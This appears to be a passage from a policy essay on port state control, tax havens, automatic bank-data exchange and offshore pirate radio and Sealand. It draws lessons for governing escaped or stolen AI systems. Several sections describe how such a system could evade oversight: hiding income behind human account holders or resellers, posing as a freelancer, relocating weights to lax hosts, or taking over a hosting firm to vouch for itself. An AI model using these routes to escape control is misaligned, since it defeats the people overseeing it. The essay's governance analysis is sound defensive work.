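A flag with a detention rate of exactly 7 percent would have Np detentions on average. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary by chance. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets each limit so that such a flag would cross it by chance only about 5 percent of the time. The 0.5 corrects for detentions being whole numbers.

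With 100 inspections, Np is 7 and the square root is about 2.55, so the black limit is about 11.7 and the white limit about 2.3. A flag with 12 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 2 or fewer goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed.

The lists that took effect on July 1, 2026 contain 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags. They include the following, with limits rounded to whole numbers:

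| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | 0 | 6 | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 26 | 46 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

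India is on a worse list than Panama despite a much lower detention rate, because its ships had only 45 inspections, too few to rule out luck as the reason for the low rate. Cameroon has the worst record. Its detentions would exceed the limit for the black list even if the allowed rate were 25 percent.

The Paris MoU's description of white-list flags as "significantly better than average" is misleading, because its formula compares them with a detention rate of 7 percent, while the actual average over the three years was about 4 percent. Panama made the white list with a rate almost one and a half times that average. The high benchmark also helps explain why there are four times as many white flags as black ones.

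The Paris MoU will change its method for rating performance on July 6, 2027. Its *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out the new rule for the organisations that certify ships and states that it will be consistent with the rule for flags. Organisations with a detention rate below the actual average will be rated high, those from the average up to twice the average will be rated medium, and those at twice the average or more will be rated low. If the same thresholds apply to flags, Panama and Liberia would both drop to the medium list on their current figures.

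A white-list flag can reduce inspections from two a year to one every two or three years, which saves owners time in port. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026 after several years on the grey list. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* links the change to Panama's purge of its register. Panama's three-year detention rate was 5.9 percent, but its rate was 5.2 percent in 2024 and 5.4 percent in 2025, which implies a considerably higher rate in 2023.

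Expelling ships probably helped Panama's score, but it improved safety less than the new grade suggests, because the ships could keep sailing under other flags. Ships flying ten black-listed flags now account for about 5 percent of inspections and 20 percent of detentions in the Paris MoU region.

### Whether inspections work

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found from Swedish inspection records that ships tended to have fewer deficiencies at their next inspection, as one would expect if owners fix the problems that inspectors find. This is better evidence that inspections work than a count of inspections.

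It does not show how large the effect is. Researchers can compare results only for ships that come back, and an owner who expects to fail again may send the ship elsewhere. Some ships would also do better the second time without any deterrent effect, because they happened to be in unusually bad condition at the first inspection. And fewer deficiencies may not mean fewer accidents if owners mainly fix what inspectors are likely to check.

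According to WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MoU makes the stronger claim that it has helped to eliminate substandard shipping. As proof, it cites a falling casualty rate in its region and the strong correlation of that rate with its detention rate. But both rates could have fallen because owners replaced old ships with new ones, so the correlation alone cannot show how many accidents the inspections prevented.

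In Europe the detention rate has gone the other way, from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025. The Paris MoU worries that standards are slipping, but found no particular kind of deficiency that explained the increase. The rate was almost 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so starting from 2019 makes the rise look larger. A higher rate could mean that ships have become worse or that inspectors have become better at choosing which ones to board. A flag's detention rate also does not show what share of its ships are unsafe, because inspectors visit risky ships more often, and visit ships even more often if their flag is on the black list.

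Even strict rules leave some ships uninspected. Under the EU directive, a country meets its obligations if it misses no more than 10 percent of the ships it must inspect, or 40 percent if the number of those ships exceeds its assigned share of inspections. Ships that call only at night or leave too soon for a proper inspection do not count as missed, although countries must make arrangements to inspect those that regularly call at night.

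Standards and results also differ by region. In the Black Sea, inspectors detained 9.07 percent of the ships they inspected in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. This figure seems to be a share of ships, while the Paris figure is a share of inspections, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The gap could reflect worse ships, stricter officers or both.

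An owner can exploit these differences by moving a substandard ship to a region with laxer ports. A Paris ban applies only in the Paris region. The group notifies several other regional groups and the US Coast Guard of each ban, but the owner may still find work for the ship where nobody acts on the notice. Ships that pass along the coast without calling at a port, as many shadow-fleet tankers do, avoid the system altogether.

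### Checking where fish came from

Governments later used ports against illegal fishing. They negotiated the Agreement on Port State Measures through the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 2009, and it took effect in 2016. A foreign fishing vessel must ask permission before it enters a port and give details of its licences and catch. If the port state has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must refuse entry, or let the vessel in only to inspect it and take action against it. It must also deny such a vessel use of the port to land fish, refuel or take on supplies.

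A safety inspector checks a ship's condition in port and can see a defect such as a broken fire door directly. A fisheries inspector mostly wants to know what the vessel did earlier, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, and has to reconstruct it from licences, logbooks, tracking data and the fish in the hold. Fisheries inspections therefore depend more on other countries' records.

The agreement has weaknesses similar to those of the Paris system. A vessel's operator can look for a port in a country that has not joined or does not check carefully, or transfer the catch to a cargo ship at sea. The agreement's effect is also hard to measure, because nobody has a reliable count of illegally caught fish and a vessel refused at one port may land its catch at another.

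### Where an AI service enters port

A country could use a similar method against an AI system that runs abroad. The system's operator might never enter the country, but a service needs customers and a way to collect payment to earn money there. It may also need an app store or a cloud account. These are the closest equivalents to ports, and an inspector could check something different through each.

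A cloud account is the closest equivalent to a ship in port, because the computer is within reach of local law. The inspector could ask the cloud company who rented the machine, who pays for it and what model it runs. If a developer had reported stolen weights, the company could compare them with the file on the machine. The thief might have altered the file, so the inspector might also ask both models the same unusual questions and compare the answers. A close match would be good reason for suspicion but probably not proof.

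An app store could require publishers to name the model behind their service and show they have the right to use it. A payment company could check who owns the business and where its revenue goes. Large business customers could ask for the same evidence, as a company that charters a ship asks for its certificates.

These checks would work best if they applied to every foreign service, including those from countries without any AI law. A permissive host could still promise not to interfere with a system on its own territory, but it could not sell an exemption from the rules of other markets. Banning all AI services from an uncooperative country would be much harsher, since it would also exclude companies that could pass an inspection.

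AI inspectors would need to agree on what to look for. Ship inspectors apply international conventions and protocols, and the 2018 text of the Paris memorandum names 17. AI has no comparable body of technical standards. It would be easier to start with origin, as fisheries inspectors do. An inspector can ask whether an operator obtained a model's weights lawfully without having a theory of what makes the model safe. But this would do little against a self-sovereign agent that breaks no law and runs on weights anyone may download.

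The number of accounts would also be a problem. The whole Paris region needs only about 16,500 inspections a year. Suppose cloud companies had a million accounts to check and ten of them belonged to escaped systems. A test that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Companies would need something like the ship risk profile to decide which accounts to examine first, perhaps with extra points for heavy chip use and an owner nobody can identify.

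### Systems that never call at a port

An inspector who finds an escaped system running on a local cloud can have the machine switched off. If the system runs abroad and sells its services locally, the inspector can cut off its local income but cannot shut it down.

Port inspections put pressure on people who need the port. A company selling a popular chatbot that runs on a stolen model would similarly need access to large markets, and losing that access might ruin it. Closing a market would have no effect on an intelligence service that used the same model only for its own work.

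A self-supporting agent would be somewhere in between, because it needs income but can hide the source. A harbour official can hardly overlook a tanker, but a translation agency that hires an agent online may see only a freelancer with a bank account. That account could belong to a person who takes a share of the money. The agent could also sell through a reseller that has passed every check. Inspectors under the Paris Memorandum have to board any ship they cannot identify, but an online marketplace could not follow such a rule if it mistook the agent for a human user.

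## Bank secrecy, tax havens and automatic exchange of information

For most of the twentieth century, tax offices had no good way to find out who owned a foreign bank account. A French bank reports its customers' interest and dividends to the French tax office, so a customer who leaves them off a tax return is easy to catch. Swiss banks reported nothing to France, so the French authorities had to rely on what customers declared.

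Owning an account abroad is generally legal as long as the owner declares the income, but few owners used to do so. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that owners left 90 to 95 percent of offshore financial wealth unreported in 2007 and 2008. Ten years later, banks in more than a hundred countries and territories were routinely reporting foreigners' accounts. Few other campaigns against havens have achieved as much, although this one left some large gaps.

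### What a tax haven sells

A tax haven offers low taxes, secrecy or both. Companies mostly want the low taxes and may book their profits there openly. People who evade tax want secrecy, as do people hiding money from a spouse, a creditor or a sanctions office.

Most havens are small, and Hines (2005), in *Do Tax Havens Flourish?*, finds that the major ones account for less than 1 percent of the world's population. A large country that cuts its tax rate to attract foreign capital loses a lot of revenue from its own companies, while an island with 60,000 people has little to lose. The revenue from even a tiny share of the world's capital can pay for the island's schools.

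Havens also tend to be well governed. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) compares havens with other countries on an index that combines measures such as the rule of law, political stability and control of corruption. The index runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, with a world average of zero. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13, a difference that remained with controls for income, population and location. For a typical country with under a million people, the paper estimates that improving governance from Brazil's level to Portugal's raises the probability of being a haven from 26 to 61 percent.

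Their explanation is that a low tax rate is worth little to investors if the government might seize the investment or change the rules next year. They checked this against American companies' investments in 55 countries. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6 percent more American investment. In the other half, the tax rate made no measurable difference, so a badly governed country would apparently attract very little extra investment even if it cut its taxes to zero.

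The estimate for small countries is based on only 56 of them and is borderline statistically significant. Causation could also run the other way, since income from haven business might pay for better courts. Dharmapala and Hines found that efficient bureaucracy in the early 1980s also predicted haven status, but most of the havens already had that status by then. Their analysis left out Liberia, a haven whose government had collapsed in civil war, because it was such an outlier.

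A customer of a haven needs protection from both foreign governments and the haven itself. Lawlessness makes a haven less attractive, because officials who ignore foreign court orders may also ignore the customer's property rights. This matters less to people who can protect themselves with bribes or guns. The same article cites a finding by the economist Joel Slemrod that quality of government did not predict which countries the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accused of helping money launderers.

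### Asking about one taxpayer at a time

Before automatic reporting, a tax office could ask a treaty partner about a foreign account, but it had to name the taxpayer and document its suspicion, so it could not ask for a list of account holders. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) report in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the United States made only 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, under more than 80 treaties. In 2008 a single Swiss bank, UBS, admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

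American prosecutors pursued UBS instead of its clients. The bank had a large business in the United States that a criminal conviction could have ended. In February 2009 it paid $780 million and handed over some clients' names to avoid a trial. That August the Swiss government agreed to process a request for details of about 4,450 more accounts.

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 agreements to exchange bank information on request. All of them promised within five days to do so, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens had signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third were with other havens, which helped them reach 12 while giving up little secrecy.

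Johannesen and Zucman measured what happened to the money using confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements. The figures covered deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositors' country. Johannesen and Zucman could therefore track, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries signed an agreement, and compare them with deposits between pairs of countries that had no agreement.

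"The End of Bank Secrecy?" estimates that when a country signed an information-exchange treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11 percent. Some of the deposits belonged to companies with no interest in hiding them, so the paper suggests that tax evaders moved roughly twice that share of theirs. Most of the money did not return home. Each further treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in havens it had no treaty with, and had no effect on their deposits in havens where it already had one. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent.

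A secretly taped conversation in France is consistent with these figures. One of the country's richest people had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts, and on the tape a wealth manager advised moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had such an agreement with France.

The treaties probably caused the movement. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to them. The evidence for displacement is a little weaker than for the 11 percent fall, because the effect disappears in the most demanding test, which allows for separate yearly shocks to every country and every haven. The figures also cover only bank deposits, and most offshore wealth is in stocks and bonds.

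### A 30 percent penalty on banks

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). It requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report the accounts to the IRS, the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest, dividends or certain other income from the United States must hold back 30 percent of the payment. A bank that receives $100 million in interest on American bonds would lose $30 million, even if most of the bonds belonged to customers who had never been to America.

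The United States has no power to search a bank in Zurich, but under FATCA it can penalize one that does not comply, because American companies withhold the penalty from payments to the bank before the money leaves the country. A bank could avoid the penalty by holding no American assets, but an international bank needs access to dollar markets and can hardly stay out of the world's largest stock and bond markets.

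Banks also need the United States for payments. Wegelin, a Swiss private bank founded in 1741, had no branches outside Switzerland and took on American clients who were leaving UBS. It handled dollars through an account at a bank in Connecticut. American authorities seized about $16 million from that account in 2012, and Wegelin pleaded guilty the following January and closed.

Local secrecy laws stopped many banks from complying with FATCA, which gave the banks a strong reason to want those laws changed. Their governments negotiated agreements with Washington. Under many of these, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data on. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 113 countries with FATCA agreements.

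Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents, and in 2014 they agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD had modelled on FATCA. Banks and other financial institutions find out where each customer is resident for tax. Once a year they report foreign residents' balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the local tax authority, which forwards the data to the customers' home countries. The reports don't depend on any prior suspicion of the customer. 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

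The standard has no equivalent of the 30 percent penalty. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a law journal article, proposes adding one to push more countries and banks to join.

### What automatic exchange changed

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers used the tax administration's data. Parrinello reports that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimates in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion worldwide fell by a factor of about three in ten years. The worldwide estimate is much less certain, because Denmark has an unusually capable tax office and many countries make poor use of the data they receive.

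Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, put offshore wealth at about 7 percent of the world's household financial wealth, much the same as in 2001. Most of the accounts are still offshore, but tax offices can see more of them. Faye and colleagues conclude that tax evasion cannot be the main reason for holding money offshore today.

Automatic exchange also depends on who does the reporting. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked account data from a bank on the Isle of Man. They found that the bank did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. Smaller firms, such as investment funds and companies that manage trusts, had to report it instead. Parrinello points out that customers sometimes control these firms and so, in effect, report on themselves.

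Other customers moved their money into assets the standard didn't cover, such as property. About 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property. Some customers bought a second citizenship, for as little as $100,000, and let their bank report them to the wrong country. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto-assets, but only 26 had committed to exchange it on property.

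Researchers disagree about how much the system still misses, partly because nobody can observe hidden wealth directly. Parrinello's preliminary estimate is that havens report about 40 percent less wealth than they hold. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026) estimates coverage at 38 to 93 percent, depending on the country. Enforcement inside the haven seems to matter a great deal. According to research Parrinello cites, customers brought home up to 73 percent more money from havens that enforced the rules strictly, but did not respond where enforcement was weak.

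Poor countries have gained least from automatic exchange. To receive data, a country must normally be able to collect and send it, and many lack the staff and secure computer systems to do so. Godar and Vergara find that 37 percent of the offshore wealth of people in sub-Saharan Africa falls outside automatic exchange, as does 48 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. For Europe and North America the figure is close to zero, at least formally.

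### The largest country outside the system

The United States does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some data to its FATCA partners but receives much more. American banks do not have to identify or report the people behind an account that belongs to a company. A Mexican who holds a Miami bank account through a shell company can therefore go unreported to the Mexican tax office.

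*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) examines the standard's effect on bank deposits from 2014 to 2017. It compares havens with other countries, where the standard should not have driven deposits away. It estimates that deposits fell by 11.5 percent in havens, or about $45 billion, and rose by about $55 billion in the United States. Because these are separate estimates, they do not prove that the same money moved from one place to the other, but they suggest that the United States became a refuge for at least some of it.

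Latin America has the most to lose from this. Godar and Vergara estimate that 44 percent of Latin Americans' offshore wealth is in the United States. Automatic exchange covers 76 percent of the region's offshore wealth if the United States reports as promised, but only 44 percent if money there stays hidden. The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) says the United States had become the favourite destination for hiding wealth abroad by 2021. The network campaigns against tax havens, and its ranking partly reflects the size of the American financial system.

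The United States, which did the most to break Swiss bank secrecy, thus provides a fair amount of secrecy itself. Other governments have no good way to force it to stop, because it controls the chokepoint that worked on Swiss banks.

### Why the last haven costs most

Johannesen and Zucman found that each treaty shifted business to the havens that had not signed. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, working paper 2010, journal version 2012) had already modelled how such shifts affect a haven's willingness to close. In the model, a high-tax country pays two havens to close. Some of its residents' capital never leaves, some will go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of language or distance, and the rest goes wherever the fee is lowest.

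Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's residents own $100 billion and are taxed 1 percent of it a year. $60 billion always stays at home, $10 billion will go only to haven A, $10 billion will go only to haven B, and $20 billion will go to whichever haven is cheaper. A haven can charge at most 1 percent, because above that paying the tax would be cheaper.

With both havens open, each can count on $100 million a year from its loyal customers. Either could cut its fee to attract the $20 billion, but it would then earn less from its loyal customers. In the model, this competition cancels any gain, and each haven earns $100 million on average. If A closes, its loyal customers take their money home and B has no competitor. B can then charge the full 1 percent on $30 billion and earn $300 million.

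| Approach | Cost of closing A | Cost of closing B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint offer | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| A first, then B | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |

Closing both havens brings $40 billion back into the tax system, which raises $400 million in tax. The joint offer costs $200 million. Buying the havens out one at a time uses up all the new revenue and leaves residents $200 million worse off, because they now pay $400 million in tax instead of $200 million in fees to the havens. Buying out only A is no better. The country collects $100 million in tax from A's customers and spends it on compensating A, while B doubles or triples its fees.

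The joint offer works because the country pays neither haven unless both accept, so neither can hope to be the last one open. It is cheaper only because $20 billion can move between havens. Without that money, both methods would cost the same. Both havens might still refuse if each expected the other to, but the country could prevent this by promising a small payment to any haven that accepts alone.

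If a joint offer is impossible, Elsayyad and Konrad advise closing the larger haven first. If haven A had $15 billion in loyal capital and haven B had $5 billion, closing A first would cost $400 million in total. Closing B first would cost about $457 million, because A would then have a monopoly. They note that most treaties after 2009 were with smaller havens.

The model leaves out that real governments threatened havens more than they paid them, and that they did not act as a single country. It also leaves out that a haven's income depends on whether its customers expect it to resist pressure. *Coordination and the fight against tax havens* (Konrad and Stolper, 2016) presents a later model built around this dependence. If investors think a haven will give in, they leave, and the haven then has less reason to resist. Pressure can therefore succeed against one haven and fail against another.

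FATCA made it much less advantageous to be the last holdout, because a bank in Singapore that refused to comply faced the same 30 percent penalty whether or not Swiss banks complied.

### Blacklists

Governments have also tried to shame havens into changing. The OECD published a list of tax havens in 2000, and by 2004 only five places had not promised to cooperate. The promises were easy to make, but Elsayyad and Konrad count only 100 information agreements between OECD countries and financial centres from 2000 until the G20's threat in 2009.

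The lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, have more effect. Its grey list names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their controls. Its black list, which has included Iran and North Korea for years, names countries against which the FATF asks others to take special precautions or countermeasures. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks often respond by asking more questions, delaying transfers or closing accounts. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. That is a very large effect, though countries are often listed when they have other troubles that would also deter investors.

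Critics object that weak states get listed while strong ones are spared. A small country can lose access to foreign banks over a fault that would bring a large one only an embarrassing report. In 2016 the FATF's own assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it never went on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

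The FATF grey-listed Turkey, one of its own members, in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022, and both made changes and got off the list in 2024. That year it also decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. But its members decide by consensus, which makes it difficult to list a powerful member or its friends. *Outlaw Heaven*, a conference paper on why states become tax havens, counts weak international punishment among the benefits of being one.

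### A minimum tax on large companies

Automatic exchange does not address companies that use havens openly. To tax their profits, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax for multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If a German group of that size earns $100 million in Bermuda and pays no tax there, Germany may collect $15 million. If the parent company's country does not collect the tax, other countries where the group operates may do so.

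Bermuda does not have to join the agreement. But if it doesn't collect the $15 million, another government will, so Bermuda has reason to collect it first. It introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinationals in 2025. Havens that stay out of the agreement gain little, as do flag states that reject the safety conventions.

The global minimum corporate tax has become much weaker since 2021. Its supporters first expected it to raise worldwide corporate tax revenue by nearly 10 percent, according to eucrim's *Research Team Published 2024 Report on Global Tax Evasion*, but a growing list of loopholes reduced the expected gain. In January 2026 the countries that negotiate the rules agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Bermuda and other host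 jurisdictions may still tax American subsidiaries on their own territory, but a haven that mostly serves American companies now has less to lose by cutting its rate again.

### Applying the same pressure to AI hosts

A self-supporting AI agent would have an even stronger reason than a company to want an honest host country. It might hold savings and rent expensive chips, but in most countries it could not own property or sue, so a corrupt official could take the money, resell the chips and keep a copy of the weights. The agent would be safest in a well-run country, but such countries usually have banks and trade that other governments can threaten. Thieves running stolen weights for an intelligence service would not have to worry about being robbed by their host, because the host would be their employer.

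Experience with tax treaties suggests that a partial coalition would mostly push escaped systems into countries outside it. If thirty countries made cloud companies check their customers' identities, operators with something to hide would leave first, much as depositors left Guernsey. A system's weights could move within hours, but the system would need available chips in the new country. Finding enough chips would slow down a whole industry, but a single system might need only a few machines.

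Scarcity would also let the remaining hosts charge more. The temptation for a government would depend on the number of customers. Tax havens compete for trillions of dollars, while a handful of escaped models might not bring in enough to justify the diplomatic trouble. Elsayyad and Konrad's model fits better if many ordinary AI companies also want to avoid regulation, because the host could then earn substantial revenue from them while also sheltering escaped models.

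A large country that stayed out of information exchange could do more damage than several small havens. If the United States or China declined to share information about who uses its data centres, an escaped system could hide among millions of legitimate customers there, even if the country never advertised itself as a haven. Other governments would also find it hard to threaten a country that supplies their chips or cloud services.

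FATCA's success suggests putting pressure on the companies that a host relies on. Chip makers, for example, could refuse to supply or repair machines for any data-centre operator that does not report its large customers. An operator in a permissive country would then face the penalty directly, whatever its government thought, and might lobby to change the law, as banks did.

This threat would be weaker than FATCA in one important way. A bank receives American interest and dividends all year round, so the FATCA penalty reduces its income at once, but a data centre that already has its chips can keep running them for years. The threat would work better on operators that want to expand, or that depend on foreign software and payments every month.

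The reporting duty would also have to fall on a company with something to lose. If any small hosting firm could report on its own customers, an agent could gain control of one and vouch for itself, as the investors on the Isle of Man did.

A system as good as Denmark's might still be inadequate for controlling stolen AI models. A tax office that uncovers 70 percent of hidden wealth recovers most of the missing revenue, and the wealth it misses does not grow as a result. If governments found 70 percent of the copies of a stolen model, the operators of the remaining copies could make more.

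## Pirate radio, Sealand and hosting beyond territorial waters

Ship registries and tax havens belong to states, whose trade and diplomatic relations other governments can threaten. A few entrepreneurs have instead looked for places with no government. In the 1960s, some set up radio stations at sea off Britain and the Netherlands, and in 2000 an internet company tried to do the same with computer servers.

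### Broadcasting from outside the three-mile limit

Broadcasting was a state monopoly in most of western Europe, and the BBC played very little pop music. Britain's territorial sea extended only three miles from the coast, so a foreign ship anchored a little further out could broadcast to London without a licence. Robertson (1982), in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, counts as many as eleven offshore stations in the mid-1960s, some on ships and some on abandoned wartime forts. A survey commissioned by one of them, Radio Caroline, put its audience and that of its rival Radio London at over eight million. Advertising funded the stations, and Radio London sold more than £1 million of it in 1966, according to an estimate that Grimmelmann (2012) cites in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*.

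Governments complained that the stations interfered with other broadcasts and with ship and aircraft radio. Robertson doubts that interference was their main concern, because 315 of Europe's 521 medium-wave stations were themselves outside the agreed frequency plan in 1967. He thinks the threat to state monopolies mattered more.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, prohibited broadcasting from ships in 1959 but had no power to enforce the rule. On the high seas only the flag state could act against a ship. The stations were called pirates, but piracy in law involves violence or robbery, and no government seriously claimed the right to seize them on that basis.

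### Punishing the suppliers

European governments targeted the people on shore, which required neither a navy nor a new theory of who controls the high seas. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965), signed in Strasbourg, required each member to punish its own citizens for running an offshore station, wherever they did it. Members also had to punish anyone on their territory who knowingly helped by providing equipment, repairs, supplies, transport, programmes or advertising.

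Britain's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* made it a crime to take food to an offshore pirate station, carry a disc jockey out to it, write a song for it to broadcast or print its programme times. Advertising counted as taking place wherever people could hear the broadcast, so a French company that bought airtime in Paris committed an offence in Britain, at least on paper. The maximum penalty was two years in prison, and company directors could be personally liable. The Act made exceptions for rescuing people and bringing a doctor.

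Most of the stations had closed by the time the Act took effect on August 14, 1967. Radio Caroline stayed on the air and moved its supply base to the Netherlands, which had not yet joined the agreement. But it had lost its British advertisers, and in March 1968 the Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed both away over unpaid bills.

Ireland passed a similar law, the Oireachtas' *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968*. The *European Agreement for the prevention of broadcasts* did not bind the Netherlands until September 1974, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and in the meantime several stations operated from the Dutch coast. Radio Caroline came back in 1972. Robertson, writing in 1982, treats it as finished because its ship had sunk, but it returned on another ship in 1983 and broadcast from the sea until 1990.

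Competition from the BBC contributed to the decline alongside the laws. In September 1967 the BBC opened a pop station, Radio 1, and hired many of the pirates' disc jockeys. Robertson thinks official stations could probably have put the pirates out of business within weeks by copying their programmes. The ban and Radio 1 arrived within seven weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. The ban closed stations before Radio 1 opened, but Radio 1 may explain why so few listeners demanded their return.

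Governments later gave themselves the power to board the ships as well. Article 109 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers unauthorised broadcasting to the general public from the high seas. The flag state may prosecute those responsible, and so may their home country, any state where people can receive the broadcast, and any state whose authorised radio services suffer interference. A warship of one of these states may board the station, arrest the people and seize the transmitter. *Unauthorised broadcasting on the high seas* (Guilfoyle, 2009) calls this the "most unusual form of criminal jurisdiction" in the convention. By the time the convention took effect in 1994, almost all the stations had gone.

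Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would not cover a ship full of AI servers, because answering a customer's request is not a broadcast to the general public. It would be easier to adapt the older method of punishing a pirate station's suppliers and advertisers. A government could make it a crime to knowingly sell chips, fuel or satellite bandwidth to such a ship, or to buy its services. This crime would be harder to prove than advertising on pirate radio, because police could identify a station's advertisers by listening to its broadcasts, while an AI system's customers can stay private.

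### A fort with its own prince

Roy Bates, a former British army major, ran a station called Radio Essex from Knock John, a fort in the Thames Estuary. In November 1966 a court fined him £100 because the fort was inside territorial waters. That Christmas he moved to Roughs Tower, a platform on two concrete legs about seven miles off the port of Felixstowe. Radio Caroline also wanted the tower, and Bates and his teenage son Michael eventually kept its men away with an air rifle and petrol bombs.

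British officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. On September 2, 1967, he declared the platform an independent state, the Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince. The new broadcasting law applied to forts on the high seas as well as ships, and Bates never got a radio station running on the platform.

In May 1968 Michael Bates fired a pistol across the bow of a ship that was servicing a buoy near Sealand. Prosecutors charged him and his father under the Firearms Act when they next came ashore, but in October the court threw the case out because Parliament had not extended the Act beyond territorial waters. The judge said that Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to carry a gun even in Istanbul or Buenos Aires. Grimmelmann shows that the ruling was much narrower than a finding that Sealand is independent, which is how Sealand's supporters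 often present it.

The government could have passed such a law, and its lawyers drafted one. But ministries concluded that Bates was doing no actual harm and that nothing justified using force, so Sealand survived.

Bates's legal claim rested on a common test of statehood from the 1933 Montevideo Convention, which requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. A German court rejected the claim in 1978, holding that a man-made platform is not part of the earth's surface and that Sealand's supposed citizens shared no community life. No state has recognised Sealand. In October 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea from three miles to twelve, which put the platform well inside British waters, but Sealand replied that it was already a state by then.

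The following year, the American radio operator Allan Weiner registered a ship, the *Sarah*, in Sealand and anchored it off Long Island to broadcast to New York. American officials served a court order within three days of the first broadcast. The court treated the *Sarah* as an American ship despite its Sealand registration, because Weiner had bought a four-dollar Maine fishing licence to get the ship out of Boston harbour.

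### The data haven

Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey wanted to build a data haven, where customers could store and publish material that was illegal at home. They first considered the Caribbean island of Anguilla, but it banned pornography and gambling, and a court there could close a company. In 2000 they opened HavenCo on Sealand instead.

HavenCo expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its email away from courts. It would host casinos and pornography but not spam, hacking, child pornography or laundered drug money. The servers would be in one of the tower's legs, in a room filled with nitrogen so that an intruder would need breathing equipment. Guards with heavy machine guns would protect them. One forecast put revenue at up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

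At a hacker conference in 2003, Lackey described how HavenCo had actually operated. There was no nitrogen, and the company kept visitors out of the leg because there was almost nothing in it. HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then the firm that provided service over it went bankrupt, which cut HavenCo off for two months. The replacement satellite link carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Attacks that flooded the network with traffic sometimes took it down for days.

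HavenCo covered its running costs but had also promised the Bates family large cash payments, because it expected to be rich soon. The family did not insist on these payments until late 2001. According to Lackey, an adviser to the family then began to interfere in technical decisions and worried that HavenCo was bad for Sealand's image. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand, using DVDs he had bought legally. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act. Lackey complained that he faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

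That November he agreed to let Sealand take over the company and pay its debts. He says the family broke the agreement within days, kept his computers and never paid the $220,000 it owed him. Michael Bates disputes this and says he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo for almost nothing. The new management banned copyright infringement and pornography illegal in the EU. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

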